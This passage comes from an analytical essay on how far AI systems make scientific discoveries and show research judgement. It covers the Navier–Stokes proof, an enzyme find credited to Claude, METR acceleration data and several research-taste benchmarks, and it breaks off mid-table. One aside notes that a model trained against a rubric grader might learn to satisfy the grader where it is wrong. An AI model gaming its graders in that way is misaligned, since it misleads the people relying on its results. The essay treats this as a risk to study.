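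Much of the work was a very large search. According to International Business Times' *OpenAI Says AI Agents Solved $1M Navier-Stokes Math Problem In 88 Hours*, OpenAI first had nearly 100 agents work on a related problem about the Euler equations, which describe fluids without friction. This took them about 50 hours. OpenAI then put roughly 10,000 agents on Navier–Stokes, and after 88 hours they had a proof, which another model translated into Lean in 17 hours. The agents on the main problem exchanged 2.7 million messages and wrote about 130 billion tokens (the word fragments that models read and write).

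People had noticed this gap long before. Martin Hairer, a mathematician at EPFL in Switzerland, said in NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) that everyone had expected this to be the next Millennium problem to be solved. OpenAI began on 1 September, after hearing rumours that Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University had solved a related problem. OpenAI also chose the easier problem to try first, so the agents' success on it is not an example of a model finding its own stepping stone. Rumours about the proof's origins circulated among mathematicians before the announcement, and Howlett (2026), in *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy*, reports that OpenAI denied all the allegations. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) credits AI in its headline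 and "Mathematicians at OpenAI" in its summary.

The Clay institute had not accepted the proof when OpenAI announced it. Two weeks later, NPR reported that mathematicians believed it was correct but had learned very little from it. The manuscript is 166 dense pages long. James Maynard of Oxford said it had been very difficult to get any human understanding from it, and Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University thought it could advance the field only after serious rewriting. Buckmaster had hoped that insight into the problem would bring a new toolkit for understanding complicated flows. So far the proof has answered a question mathematicians had already posed, but it hasn't provided that toolkit. The agents may have found a useful concept that is hard to pick out of the manuscript, or they may have found a long argument that teaches nothing general. Mathematicians can't tell which until someone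 understands the argument.

That job is growing. In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts from the model behind the Navier–Stokes proof (*Sharing AI progress in mathematics*). Many came with Lean proofs, and OpenAI warned that the others could contain errors.

### The enzyme system credited to Claude

In the mathematical cases, people supplied the question, but Anthropic's biologists wanted to know whether a model could notice something odd that nobody had told it to look for. *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays*, by Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues, explains that biologists usually search genetic databases with programs that sort sequences by features fixed in advance. An oddity the programmers didn't foresee goes unnoticed until an expert looks at the sequence, and experts can't look at billions of sequences.

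The team chose a family of enzymes called reverse transcriptases, which copy RNA into DNA. Claude agents then surveyed the surrounding DNA across 1.9 billion protein clusters. Their top candidates included a group of these enzymes in very large viruses that infect bacteria. Each enzyme's gene sat beside a partner gene and a row of repeated units, each about 200 DNA letters long. Session transcripts show that Claude found the group by reading the DNA directly and recognising that the repeats were unusual. The repeats are highly active during infection, which suggests that they have a function.

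*Anthropic Says Its A.I. Discovered a New Enzyme System* (Bassi, 2026) reports that Anthropic's own experts could not say what the system does or whether it will be useful. Bassi still considers the work a major advance because the AI did it mostly on its own. Of the four steps, people picked the territory, Claude noticed the anomaly and judged it worth attention, and the showing has barely begun. Ruthenis could also point out that Claude may have recognised a famous pattern in a new place, since a row of repeats next to an enzyme gene is what CRISPR, the bacterial defence system behind modern gene editing, looks like in a genome. Human biologists do the same, and it still counts as an insight if nobody had seen that instance before.

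The most serious dispute is over whether someone had already made the discovery. The New York Times's *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026) reports that a group in Copenhagen says it had studied the system for four years and had shared its findings with Claude. If that material reached the agents through training or in any other way, the finding was not original. If it did not, Claude independently found what specialists had already found, which would be some evidence of its ability even though the specialists were first. The transcripts can show what an agent did during the survey but not everything in its training data.

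Another objection would apply even if Claude had been first. MIT Technology Review's *AIを「発見の主体」に据えるAI企業、科学の営みとのずれ* (2026) describes how AI companies now present their systems as discoverers rather than as tools like microscopes. Some observers think this misrepresents science, in which new knowledge comes from collaboration and a growing stock of instruments. Forecasters can mostly set this objection aside because it is about credit. Timelines depend more on which human contributions the next discovery will still need.

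### How much discovery has sped up

The harder test is how often insights occur, which is difficult to judge from a handful of famous cases. METR ignored individual claims and looked for changes of slope in 22 public records of discovery, with January 2026 as the point where the effects of AI might start to show. It found a sharp acceleration in cybersecurity, a probable one in mathematics and no visible one in optimisation.

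The cybersecurity figures count newly disclosed vulnerabilities, which are flaws an attacker could exploit.

| Software | Disclosed in 2025 | Disclosed in 2026 | Yearly pace compared with 2025 | Share marked as AI finds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cURL | 9 | 36 (to 24 June) | about 8 times | 42% |
| OpenSSL | 6 | 39 (to 5 August) | about 11 times | 46% |
| Firefox | 210 | 342 (to 4 August) | about 2.8 times | 11% |
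| Microsoft products | 1,243 | 1,927 (to 11 August) | about 2.5 times | 1.3% |

The flaws were real, but many were minor. In cURL, a widely used tool for transferring data, 12 of the 15 AI-marked flaws had the lowest severity rating, compared with 10 of the other 21. Counts of exploited flaws grew much more slowly, though attackers can exploit a flaw months or years after it is disclosed.

The volume of mathematical work has risen faster than anyone can assess its value. Monthly submissions in combinatorics to the main preprint server rose from 377 in January to 743 in July. Solutions to Erdős problems also seem to have sped up, but METR had to guess many of the dates and can't explain an earlier rise in 2024 in its reconstruction. The lists of famous problems are too short to establish a trend. METR quotes a prediction by the mathematician Bartosz Naskręcki as an extreme view. He expects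 that by the end of 2026 about 99% of current questions will have answers and that people will understand few of them.

AI's limited contribution to optimisation is surprising, because optimisation provides what AI training needs, a number that a computer can check. METR looked at seven long-running efforts, including faster training of small neural networks, a chess engine, data compression and the theoretical limit on multiplying matrices. AI has set a record in one, cutting the time to train an image classifier by about 23%, and has made five contributions to a contest in training small language models. In the chess engine's history, METR found one change credited to a language model, which made the program 0.6% faster. Progress hasn't clearly sped up in any of the seven. Being able to check results quickly may therefore be necessary for fast progress, but it doesn't seem to be sufficient.

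METR offers several possible reasons for the differences. People may simply have spent far more on running models to find vulnerabilities, or some fields may suit language models better than others. The records may also be poor, and because AI agents collected the data, METR expects that some mistakes remain. Secrecy is the most awkward possibility for a forecaster, because AI companies have good reason to keep improvements in their own algorithms to themselves, and these discoveries would matter most for the speed of AI progress. A flat public record in optimisation is therefore compatible with rapid gains inside the companies, though it isn't evidence of them.

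### Ideas that look better before anyone tries them

Outside mathematics and software, people usually judge a new idea by asking experts, and two experiments show how misleading that can be. For *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (2024), Si, Yang and Hashimoto recruited more than 100 researchers in natural language processing, the field that studies language software. Some wrote research proposals, and others rated these and a language model's proposals without knowing which were which. The reviewers judged the model's ideas more novel than the experts' but slightly less feasible.

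For *The Ideation-Execution Gap* (2025), Si and colleagues had 43 researchers carry out randomly assigned proposals. Each spent over 100 hours and wrote a short paper, which other experts reviewed blind. Scores for the model's ideas fell significantly more than scores for the human ideas on every measure, including novelty, and the model's lead disappeared. The original ratings had apparently depended partly on how the proposals read. The ideas came from a 2024 model, so the size of the drop is weak evidence about current systems. But the same caution applies to any claim that rests on experts finding an AI's idea exciting, as several of the examples offered to Demski did.

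Few ideas get 100 hours of anyone's time. *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science* (Gamble, 2026) describes a study by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech that included a survey of 637 American and British researchers. They reported saving about seven hours a week with AI, and nearly half reported a growing backlog of untested hypotheses. *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* (Zitnik, 2026) contrasts biomedicine with mathematics, where a system can generate huge numbers of candidates and check each one at almost no cost. A biomedical test is slow and expensive, and its result often settles only part of the question.

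### Co-Scientist and the MYC protein

In one case from cancer biology, the people involved could see most of the steps. Elie Dolgin reported it in Nature in September 2026, and Infobae describes his report. Anna Pertl, a doctoral student at the Whitehead Institute in Massachusetts, was looking for ways to attack MYC, a protein that is out of control in most cancers and that researchers have tried for decades to block without success. She asked Co-Scientist, a system in which some agents generate hypotheses from the literature and others rank them in tournaments of simulated debate. The results feed into the next round.

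Pertl had therefore identified the gap herself, and Co-Scientist at first got it wrong. It treated certain clusters of proteins as the drug when they were the target, and it assumed that such clusters always switch genes on, although some switch them off. Only somebody who knew the biology could have caught these errors. Pertl and her colleague Kalon Overholt spent almost an hour correcting them before the system read any papers. Otherwise it would have spent the night on a problem that didn't exist.

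While Pertl slept, Co-Scientist read more than 700 papers, produced 108 strategies and discarded all but one. Researchers had been trying to dissolve the clusters that activate the MYC gene, and a company co-founded by Pertl's supervisor was pursuing that approach. Co-Scientist's remaining strategy was to do the opposite and glue the clusters together until the cell could no longer read the DNA. Overholt said the group had never thought of anything like it.

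This is an impressive result for generating candidate ideas. The evidence that Co-Scientist can recognise a good one is more mixed. It discarded 107 strategies and kept the one that interested the experts, but when Pertl repeated the request weeks later with the time limits and budget of a doctorate, it returned no viable hypothesis. The first run evidently didn't take into account whether Pertl had the time and money to test the idea. A single rerun can't separate the effect of the new limits from ordinary variation between runs, and an idea can be right even if it is too expensive for one student to test. Still, recognising a good idea includes choosing one that can be pursued. Infobae's account mentions no experiment on the gluing idea, so its worth is unknown.

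The division of labour matches what the developers say they intended. When Nature published papers on Co-Scientist and a similar system called Robin in May 2026, the journal's press release, carried by Nature Asia, said the systems were meant to assist researchers, not replace them. To pass the harder test from 2025, a system must do without both the hour of correction and the expert's judgement in the morning, and in this case Co-Scientist could not have managed without the correction.

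### Whether prediction can lead to a new framework

Some critics accept all these results and still think AI lacks the most valuable kind of insight. Asimov Press' *Designing AI for Disruptive Science* argues that AI excels at prediction within an existing framework, while the great advances replace the framework with a simpler one. Its best example is the physician William Farr, who mapped cholera deaths in nineteenth-century London and found more of them in low-lying districts. Those districts were closer to the contaminated Thames, but Farr blamed bad air, which he believed collected at low elevations. An AI trained on his records could have predicted outbreaks better than he did, but it would never have worked out that germs caused the disease, because the records were organised around air.

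Physicists once believed that light travelled through an invisible medium, the ether. When an experiment failed to detect it, Hendrik Lorentz kept the ether and proposed that moving objects shrink by just enough to hide it. Albert Einstein dropped the ether. At first the two theories fitted the known measurements about equally well, so a system that selected theories only by fit would have had no reason to prefer Einstein's, and more data of the same kind would not have helped. Einstein's theory proved better because of what followed from it, including the equivalence of mass and energy.

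The best reply is that this argument describes a predictor trained on one field's records, whereas current language models are trained on the literature of many fields, including rival theories within each. Asimov Press itself says that Charles Darwin took ideas from Charles Lyell's geology and Thomas Malthus's work on competition for resources. Natural selection was therefore partly a combination of known ideas, and a model trained on so much of the literature is well placed to combine ideas. Developers also no longer train models on prediction alone. A model rewarded for producing a valid proof gains nothing from agreeing with earlier writing. METR suggests that this change in training may explain why discoveries began to appear so soon after people were remarking on their absence.

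The reply is convincing about answers but less so about concepts. A program can check whether a proof is valid in terms that mathematicians have already defined, but not whether a new set of terms is worth having. One sceptic in the 2025 discussions asked what the training signal would be for the claim that Bayesian probability or category theory is a useful framework, and none of the replies named one. People find out over years whether a framework is useful, as others adopt it and get further with it.

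That delay also weakens the critics' case. Models only began settling well-known open problems in 2026, and Einstein's theory would not have looked decisive after a few months either. A clearer sign of original insight would be a model solving a problem by introducing a definition that mathematicians then adopt in their own work. The 166-page Navier–Stokes proof could contain such a definition, and the mathematicians who rewrite the proof will be the first to find out.

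## Choosing research questions and other judgements with no quick check

In most of the discoveries of 2026, people chose the question, and AI companies seem to divide the work in their own research the same way. When METR assessed the risks from agents inside four leading laboratories in February and March 2026, it saw no sign that the companies depended on agents for decisions about research direction or spending, as Kanke notes in *rTaste* (2026). OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), which covers the months to October, still describes people as a core part of the company's research. METR also closely examined Anthropic that month, but outsiders can check little of its assessment because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, according to *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

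A laboratory may keep such decisions for people out of habit or to stay in control, so none of this proves that agents would choose badly. Researchers have therefore begun to test question choice, the part of research taste concerned with which problem to work on. It may lag behind the other part, experimental taste. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) found that the best model already outdid human experts at experimental taste.

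### Why a missing reward might cause the lag

Reinforcement learning needs many attempts and a reward for each. A program can mark a thousand attempts at a mathematics problem in an afternoon, but nobody can rate research questions that way. It may take years to see whether other people build on the answer to a question, and so whether the question was worth asking. The outcome also depends on how well the team ran the study, what its rivals published and luck. No one sees what the team would have found if it had picked a different question.

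Waiting longer would not solve the problem of luck. Suppose good judgement raises a project's chance of an important result from 10% to 15%, which would be a large advantage for any laboratory. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual significance level, you would need outcomes from about 700 projects chosen with good judgement and 700 chosen without it.

Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues write in *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (2026) that models are typically worse at tasks nobody can verify by experiment or proof, because current training depends on abundant data and reliable feedback. They cite METR's risk assessment, which found agents exceptionally strong where progress is easy to verify and many approaches are easy to try, but significantly worse than human experts in judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows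 AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), MIT Technology Review gives choosing a new research direction as an example of work that is hard to reward in training.

The explanation fits the broad pattern but can't be complete. AI has added little to the public record even in optimisation, where a computer can check every result. Models learn from text as well as from rewards, and the scientific literature contains millions of questions that somebody thought worth asking. It contains far fewer questions that researchers considered and dropped, so it may be a poor guide to choosing between questions.

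### Whether skill at checkable tasks carries over

A model might acquire judgement without being rewarded for it. Choosing a research question takes abilities that mathematics and programming also exercise, such as seeing that a method can't give an answer, guessing how an experiment will turn out, or noticing an assumption that would ruin it. If training strengthens these abilities in general, judgement should improve too. Epoch AI found that scores on very different benchmarks rise together, as you would expect if this were true.

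But those benchmarks are a biased sample of tasks because, as Naam points out in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, evaluators favour well-defined tasks whose success they can judge mechanically. Choosing a research question is also partly a judgement about what is valuable, and a proof checker can't reward that judgement.

If skill at mathematics and code carries over to judgement, scores on tests of judgement should rise as models improve in those fields. If it doesn't, scores should stay roughly where they are until developers find a way to train judgement directly. Checking this requires deciding what counts as good judgement, and the available tests use quite different standards.

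### Agreement with experts

The simplest standard is what experienced researchers prefer. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) had Claude Opus 4.6 write AI safety research proposals. Four researchers scored each set of proposals from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Baig and colleagues then compared each pair's preferences with the other's, so that researchers persuading their partners could not inflate the level of agreement.

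Before discussion, the researchers agreed 53% of the time, barely above the 50% expected by chance. Some disagreed about whether a technique would work, while others had misread a proposal. After discussion, agreement rose to 68% for preferences that researchers held with strong confidence. Baig and colleagues then kept only pairs of proposals whose scores differed by at least two points, which left 92 pairs with an estimated agreement of 77%.

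On these pairs, the best model, Claude Fable 5, chose the experts' favourite 60% of the time. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol did little better than chance, even though both were among the strongest models at agentic work. That counts against the idea that agentic skill carries over to judging research. However, each model's score has a margin of error of about ten percentage points either way, so the test can't rank the models and barely distinguishes Fable 5 from chance. Fable 5 also scored 69% on 74 pairs in which the two proposals answered different prompts. Baig and colleagues found some evidence that when both proposals answered the same prompt, models gave too much weight to how closely each one answered it. This looks more like a bias that training could correct than an inability to recognise good research.

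In *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, Hall and Myers (2026) tested how well AI models choose research questions separately from how well they design studies. Their test, SnyderBench, is named after the political economist James Snyder, who once advised Hall. They gave summaries of 22 of Snyder's papers to 19 models from OpenAI and Anthropic and had each model propose 15 studies of cause and effect in American politics. PhD candidates and language models compared the proposals with condensed versions of Snyder's highly cited papers, without knowing which were which, and judged which design would answer its question more convincingly and which answer would teach them more about American politics.

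The newest models had the better research designs. They looked for natural experiments, in which similar groups are treated differently because of some accident of law or timing, while older models only compared states that adopted a policy with states that didn't. But the graders found the models' questions substantially less valuable than Snyder's.

Neither comparison is quite fair. One favours the models, because Snyder published many of the papers decades ago and had to find the data and carry out the study, whereas a model only had to describe one. The comparison of research questions favours Snyder, because few living political scientists could match the most cited papers of his whole career.

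The human graders also didn't consistently agree on which questions were better. Hall and Myers wonder whether the quality of a political question is a meaningful target, or whether people value a question partly because a person asked it. The second suggestion can't easily explain their result, because the graders didn't know who had asked each question. Random disagreement can't explain it either, since it would push the comparison towards a draw. The graders, or at least the language models among them, must have shared some preference for Snyder's questions. It is harder to say whether that preference reflects the questions' importance or only the graders' familiarity with how political scientists write.

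### Agreement with later research

An evaluator can wait and see what researchers do instead of asking for opinions. In *IdeaTaste*, Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave agents running on six models the literature of four areas of computer science up to the end of 2025. The agents wrote more than 90,000 research proposals, which Zhong and colleagues compared with the papers that people in the same areas published from January to August 2026.

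A language model summarised each document under five headings: type of contribution, problem, motivation, approach and research plan. Another step checked which headings of each human paper had a match among the most similar proposals. Rarer matches count for more, because each heading is weighted by −log₂ p, where p is the share of human papers that have a match under that heading among the other human papers most similar to them. The weight is 1 if half of them have a match and 4 if only one in sixteen does.

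People rarely match one another either. Zhong and colleagues compared human papers with other human papers in machine learning systems, one of the four areas, and the papers scored only 13.6%. The agents averaged 18% of this human level for ideas and 26% for the literature they cited.

In IdeaTaste, agents often took up the same problems as researchers but seldom the same approaches or plans. This is nearly the opposite of the SnyderBench result, where models designed studies well but chose questions badly. Both results may be right, because a design can be excellent even if no researcher used it. The results may also differ because Hall and Myers tested the most capable models available, while IdeaTaste includes small, cheap ones such as Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite.

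One objection is that research communities follow fashion, so a dull proposal would score well if fifty groups were already working on it, while a brilliant one that nobody else thought of would score nothing. Zhong and colleagues anticipated this and had experts review proposals and human papers blind. The proposals that matched no human paper got the worst reviews, which suggests that most of them were weak rather than overlooked, though the reviewers may share the fashions of their field. The comparison also gives people an advantage unrelated to taste, since someone writing in June 2026 had read that spring's papers and the agents had not.

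### Results of the agents' own experiments

Kanke tested whether agents could tell in advance which of their own ideas were worth trying, by having another model try all of them. The test used seven language processing papers from August and September 2026, recent enough that agents could find little follow-up work to repeat. Six models each worked on every paper twice, once alone and once as a team of copies with two proposers, a critic and a lead.

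Each time, the model read the paper, searched the literature and proposed five small experiments to test whether a direction deserved more work. It stated a hypothesis for each experiment and set a threshold for the result to pass. After committing to these plans, it gave the probability that each result would pass and ranked the five experiments by how worthwhile they were. The provider of Claude Opus 5.5 refused the requests for one paper, which left 83 sets of five, or 415 experiments.

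A separate model then tried to run every experiment, including those ranked last, with at most 45 minutes on a machine with one GPU. Running the low-ranked experiments is the most valuable feature of the design, because it made it possible to check whether the agents had rejected something better than their favourites. All but three experiments produced a result. Three language models audited the results without being told who had proposed the experiments, and two models searched for earlier work that had already answered each experiment's question.

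The auditors and novelty judges found 194 of the 415 experiments (47%) sound, valuable and new. It was easy for an experiment to count as new, because the papers were only weeks old. Kanke therefore added a review of how obvious each idea was and how it related to the paper. An experiment counted as non-obvious if the paper hadn't mentioned it and at least two of three model reviewers thought few or none of ten researchers would list it. Of the 194, only 73 (18% of all experiments) also went beyond the paper in a non-obvious way. About one experiment in twenty opened a new direction. On one paper, which included an argument that its method was correct, the four larger models all began with the same check of that argument, both alone and as teams.

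| Model | Sound, valuable and new, out of 5 (alone / team) | Beyond the paper and non-obvious | Results that passed the threshold (alone / team) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 2.6 / 3.3 | 42 of 70 | 24% / 16% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 3.0 / 3.7 | 42 of 70 | 27% / 33% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 3.3 / 3.1 | 10 of 65 | 53% / 44% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 2.4 / 2.9 | 7 of 70 | 57% / 53% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.7 / 2.0 | 13 of 70 | 33% / 25% |
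| Muse Spark 1.3 | 0.1 / 1.0 | 12 of 70 | 39% / 38% |

The last column covers only sound experiments, and it doesn't measure quality, because each model set its own thresholds and the two leading OpenAI models usually set stricter ones. Those two models also proposed two-thirds of the experiments that went beyond the paper in a non-obvious way. But the reviewers recommended a larger study more often for the safer experiments of Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.5. Working as a team seemed to help the two smallest models most, but the overall advantage of teams was not statistically significant.

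The rankings come closest to testing taste, and the results were disappointing. An agent's first choice was the experiment the auditors valued most in 38% of sets, against 20% for a random pick. But the experiment the agent had written down first did about as well, with a difference of three percentage points (95% confidence interval −8 to 15). Agents tended to write down the obvious experiments first and then rank the set in the order they had written it, so their rankings may reflect little further thought. Their first choices were no more likely than a random pick to be sound, valuable and new.

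The forecasts were better, but what the agents learned in preparing the experiments did not improve them. Kanke scored the forecasts by the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the result passed the threshold, 0 if not), so lower is better. Agents scored 0.192, while always forecasting the pass rate from the other papers would have scored 0.240. A fresh copy of the same model that had seen only the paper and the five plans did about as well as the agent that had searched the literature and could read the code.

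The agents knew that all five experiments would run however they ranked them, so they had no reason to rank carefully. Kanke suggests giving agents a fixed budget to divide among their own ideas, and giving people the same budget for comparison. Without human rankings, nobody knows whether researchers would have ranked their own ideas any better.

Every judgement of quality in the study also came from a language model, and two of the three auditors were models that Kanke was testing. The auditors were fairly good at catching mistakes. When another model planted one defect in each of ten finished experiments, they caught eight and raised no false alarms about the originals. But when they judged value, they ranked obvious follow-ups higher, as the agents did. If models share this preference, an agent with better taste than its auditors would lose marks for it, and the agents' 38% may partly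 measure agreement between similar models.

### Arguments with no experiment to settle them

Experiments can't settle some of the questions that matter most to people who plan research, such as which risks future AI systems will pose. Cooper and colleagues, from Anthropic and the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, use the term "conceptual reasoning" for the skill needed to answer such questions. Their Conceptual Reasoning Index combines three tests.

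| Test | Task | Material | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| LMCA | Rate arguments against a stated position | 1,461 arguments against 560 texts | 60% |
| ACCoRD | Give logically consistent probabilities and preferences | 567 checked constraints | 20% |
| DTBench | Answer problems in decision theory | 407 multiple-choice questions | 20% |

Random guessing scores 0 and a perfect score is 100. Because people's ratings of arguments vary, Cooper and colleagues estimate that even an ideal model would score only about 85 on LMCA. The practical maximum for the whole index is therefore 0.6 × 85 + 0.2 × 100 + 0.2 × 100 = 91. In August 2026, Claude Opus 5 led with 73.6 ± 2.1.

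A developer can mechanically check two-fifths of what the index covers. The experts who wrote and validated the decision theory problems agree on the answers, and Fable 5 already gets 98% of them right. ACCoRD tests, for example, whether a model gives "A and B" a higher probability than A alone. A program can spot that error, but avoiding it proves little, because a model that knew nothing about either question could pass by answering 50% to both.

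LMCA is therefore the part most relevant to judgement without a quick check. One researcher, Emery Cooper, rated nearly all the arguments. Where other people rated the same arguments, the human raters agreed with each other more than the models agreed with them, so noise in the ratings alone doesn't explain the models' shortfall. But raters who work on the same problems with the same rubric may agree for reasons other than being right.

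METR reached a similar view of the models' level in November, when *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) added tasks that depend on judgement. According to Newsroom America, models again fell short of people at scoring philosophical arguments, and METR's staff found none of the new AI evaluations they designed useful. Designing evaluations is closer to choosing research questions than anything in the index, because the designer has to decide what is worth measuring. The result is hard to interpret, however, because models would score zero whether their designs were hopeless or had only just missed being useful.

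### Training on preferences and rubrics

When real-world results come too late to serve as a reward, a developer can reward what experts prefer. The agreement rates from TASTE suggest how difficult this is. Suppose that one proposal in every pair really is better, and that each researcher identifies it with probability q, independently of the others. Two researchers then agree with probability q² + (1 − q)². The 53% agreement on first impressions implies that q is about 0.62, and the 68% agreement among researchers who had discussed the proposals and felt confident implies 0.8. A majority vote among three of these confident researchers would then be right about 90% of the time, and it would take 25 first impressions to do as well. The real advantage of the confident judgements is smaller, because people feel confident mainly about the easier pairs.

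Discussion takes a lot of experts' time, and reinforcement learning needs far more than 92 examples. A rubric may make that time go further. Cooper and colleagues gave a model their rubric and three rated arguments, then had it rate a fourth argument written by another model. The ratings were fairly accurate. They were measuring how well models argue, but a developer could use the same ratings as a reward. A model trained this way might learn to satisfy the grader even where the grader is wrong. Expert ratings carry the same risk. In an experiment by Si and colleagues, the AI research ideas that reviewers preferred lost their lead once people carried them out.

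A developer can also make judgement checkable by running the experiments. Kanke mentions two earlier projects that ran every candidate idea, one to train a model that scores hypotheses and the other to learn from large batches of results. Cost is no longer a great obstacle, at least for small experiments on language models. In rTaste, a model working alone proposed five experiments and had them carried out for about $15, or $3 each. At that price, 10,000 experiments would cost about $30,000. A model trained on the results might get much better at predicting which small experiments will work. It would learn much less about questions that take years to answer, and it might become biased towards questions that can be answered in 45 minutes.

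### Change over time

Scores on the Conceptual Reasoning Index have risen roughly in a straight line since late 2024, with no sign of levelling off. Cooper and colleagues loosely estimate that LMCA will start to reach its ceiling in about August 2027. Models improved more abruptly at study design. GPT-4's designs beat Snyder's only 9% of the time, and models kept losing for nearly two years. From January 2026, almost every new frontier model from OpenAI and Anthropic won. No program can check whether a proposed study of American politics would be convincing, so this improvement is the best evidence so far that skill carries over from checkable tasks, or that developers have found another way to teach this kind of judgement.

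Scores for choosing research questions show no such rise. Baig and colleagues plotted TASTE scores by release date and found almost every model within two standard deviations of chance, but the test had only 92 pairs, so it could have missed a modest improvement. On IdeaTaste, an older model even outscored a newer one. When agents could read one another's proposals on machine learning systems, Llama 4 Scout, from April 2025, scored 6.0% on matching ideas, and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, from July 2026, scored 2.3%. The older model is unlikely to have better taste. More probably, matching other people's papers measures something besides taste. Llama's proposals were more varied than Gemini's, which gave them more chances to match something, although Claude Haiku 4.5's were even more varied and it also scored only 2.3%.

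The remaining results each cover only a short period. Kanke ran each model once on each paper in each of the two ways, within three days in October 2026, and METR's finding about research agendas covers two months at four companies. Zhong and colleagues plan to keep scoring new proposals against the papers that researchers publish next, which will produce a series of results over time. For now, a forecaster who needs a growth rate for question choice would have to use the rate for study design or for rating arguments. Those rates may be misleading, because on SnyderBench the same models that overtook Snyder on design still mostly failed to ask better questions.

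## Choosing and interpreting experiments on a given problem

Experimental taste is skill at choosing which experiments to run on a given problem and interpreting the results. In each round of this work, a researcher forms a hypothesis, chooses an experiment that could support or refute it, predicts the result and runs the experiment. The researcher then judges whether any difference is real or due to chance, and whether to pursue the idea or drop it.

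Sherburn illustrates the loop with a sample task about choosing training text for a small language model. The researcher has about 5 billion tokens of raw web text in nine languages and may use 500 million. The score is the trained model's average error at predicting clean text, with every language counted equally. A natural first experiment gives each language the same share, about 55.5 million tokens. But the pool contains only 12 million tokens of Zulu, so the model would train on the Zulu text four or five times. The researcher could next test whether a smaller share of Zulu, with less repetition, does better, or whether stripping the cookie notices out of the German pages helps more, but each test takes time on an expensive chip.

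Good judgement saves some of that time. Someone who can foresee that an experiment will fail doesn't have to run it, and someone who knows how much scores vary by chance won't spend ten hours following up a random result. If experiments take two hours each, a researcher can run 20 of them in 40 hours. If ten of those are useless, a researcher who can tell which ones in advance gets just as far in 20 hours. Better judgement then has the same effect as a chip that runs twice as fast. This matters for timelines because computing power may be what limits AI research once AI can write all the code.

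### How TasteVal separates judgement from programming

Most tests of AI research mix judgement with programming, so a model with poor ideas and excellent code can still do well. P-Zero Research published TasteVal in October 2026 to measure judgement alone. The model being tested, the Researcher, describes experiments in words and can't write or run experiment code. A second agent, the Coder, is always Claude Opus 4.8. It runs each experiment on a single NVIDIA H100 data-centre chip and reports what happened without interpreting it. If a description leaves out something important, the Coder sends it back instead of filling the gap. Two other language models check the messages, one for vague or over-detailed instructions and the other for research advice in the Coder's reports.

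Each run ends after 40 hours of H100 time or 120 hours of elapsed time. Reasoning between experiments doesn't count toward the H100 limit. The Researcher sees each submission's score on one dataset, but only a hidden score on a second dataset counts. P-Zero wrote eight new tasks and keeps them secret. They include selecting training data, fine-tuning models, modelling human preferences and protecting models against hostile prompts. Sherburn tested 20 models released between 2023 and 2026, with six attempts per model on each task.

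The human baseline comes from 24 experts who had recently worked at places such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. P-Zero paid each expert to read up on the field for 4 to 16 hours. They then directed the same Coder under the same budgets, without AI help in designing or interpreting experiments. At least two experts attempted each task, and only the best attempt became the baseline. This is a demanding standard, because a model's result is an average over its six attempts. But with only about three experts per task, the baseline can depend on whether one person happened to do well.

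Keeping the Researcher away from the code could have made the models perform worse. Sherburn tested this by letting Opus 4.8 do both jobs, and it did about as well as when it only directed the Coder. The unfamiliar arrangement may have hurt the experts more. The best human runs had an average of 5.6 proposed experiments rejected for being too vague or otherwise breaking the rules, against 0.5 for Claude Opus 5.5. But a rejected proposal used no chip time, and the experts' rejection rate fell by 69% between the first ten hours of chip time and the last ten.

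### The compute multiplier

TasteVal's main measure is the compute multiplier:

compute multiplier = hours the expert needs to reach a score ÷ hours the model needs to reach the same score.

Two runs rarely finish with the same score, so Sherburn compares them at the final score of whichever did worse. The weaker run counts as having used its whole budget, and the stronger run counts only the hours until it first reached that score. In the paper's example, an expert finishes with a score of 1 after 40 hours, and a model passes 1 after 20 hours, so the multiplier is 40 / 20 = 2. The model's final score of 1.5 doesn't affect the multiplier. When the expert does better, the multiplier is below 1. OpenAI's o1 has a multiplier of 0.07, so the experts needed about 7% of the budget, or just under three hours, to match o1's score after 40 hours.

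The averages are geometric, so multipliers of 2 on one task and 0.5 on another average to 1. This matters because a model's multipliers on different tasks often differ by a factor of ten or more.

A direct comparison with experts works poorly for very weak and very strong models. Every run that finishes below the expert's first submission gets the same multiplier, however bad it is. For strong models, the multiplier measures how soon a model passed the expert's best score, but not by how much. Sherburn therefore compares each model with GPT-4, the experts or Claude Opus 5.0, whichever is closest in date, and converts the result into expert units. The figure for Opus 5.5, for example, comes from comparing it with Opus 5.0 and multiplying the result by an estimate of how Opus 5.0 compares with the experts. When Sherburn compared every model directly with the experts instead, the recent growth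 rate barely changed.

A multiplier of 2 means reaching the same score in half the time on the same chip, not that half as many chips would reach it in the same time. The TasteVal figures apply to research done one experiment at a time. Laboratories run many experiments at once, and they can't use the result of one to design another that is already running.

### Results for models and experts

The performance multiplier in the last column is the final score, rescaled so that a deliberately weak solution gets 0 and the best expert gets 1. It does not account for how long a run took.

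| Researcher | Compute multiplier (95% interval) | Performance multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.03 (0.01–0.08) | 0.22 |
| o1 | 0.07 (0.03–0.14) | 0.22 |
| GPT-5 | 0.12 (0.06–0.21) | 0.53 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.28 (0.16–0.54) | 0.70 |
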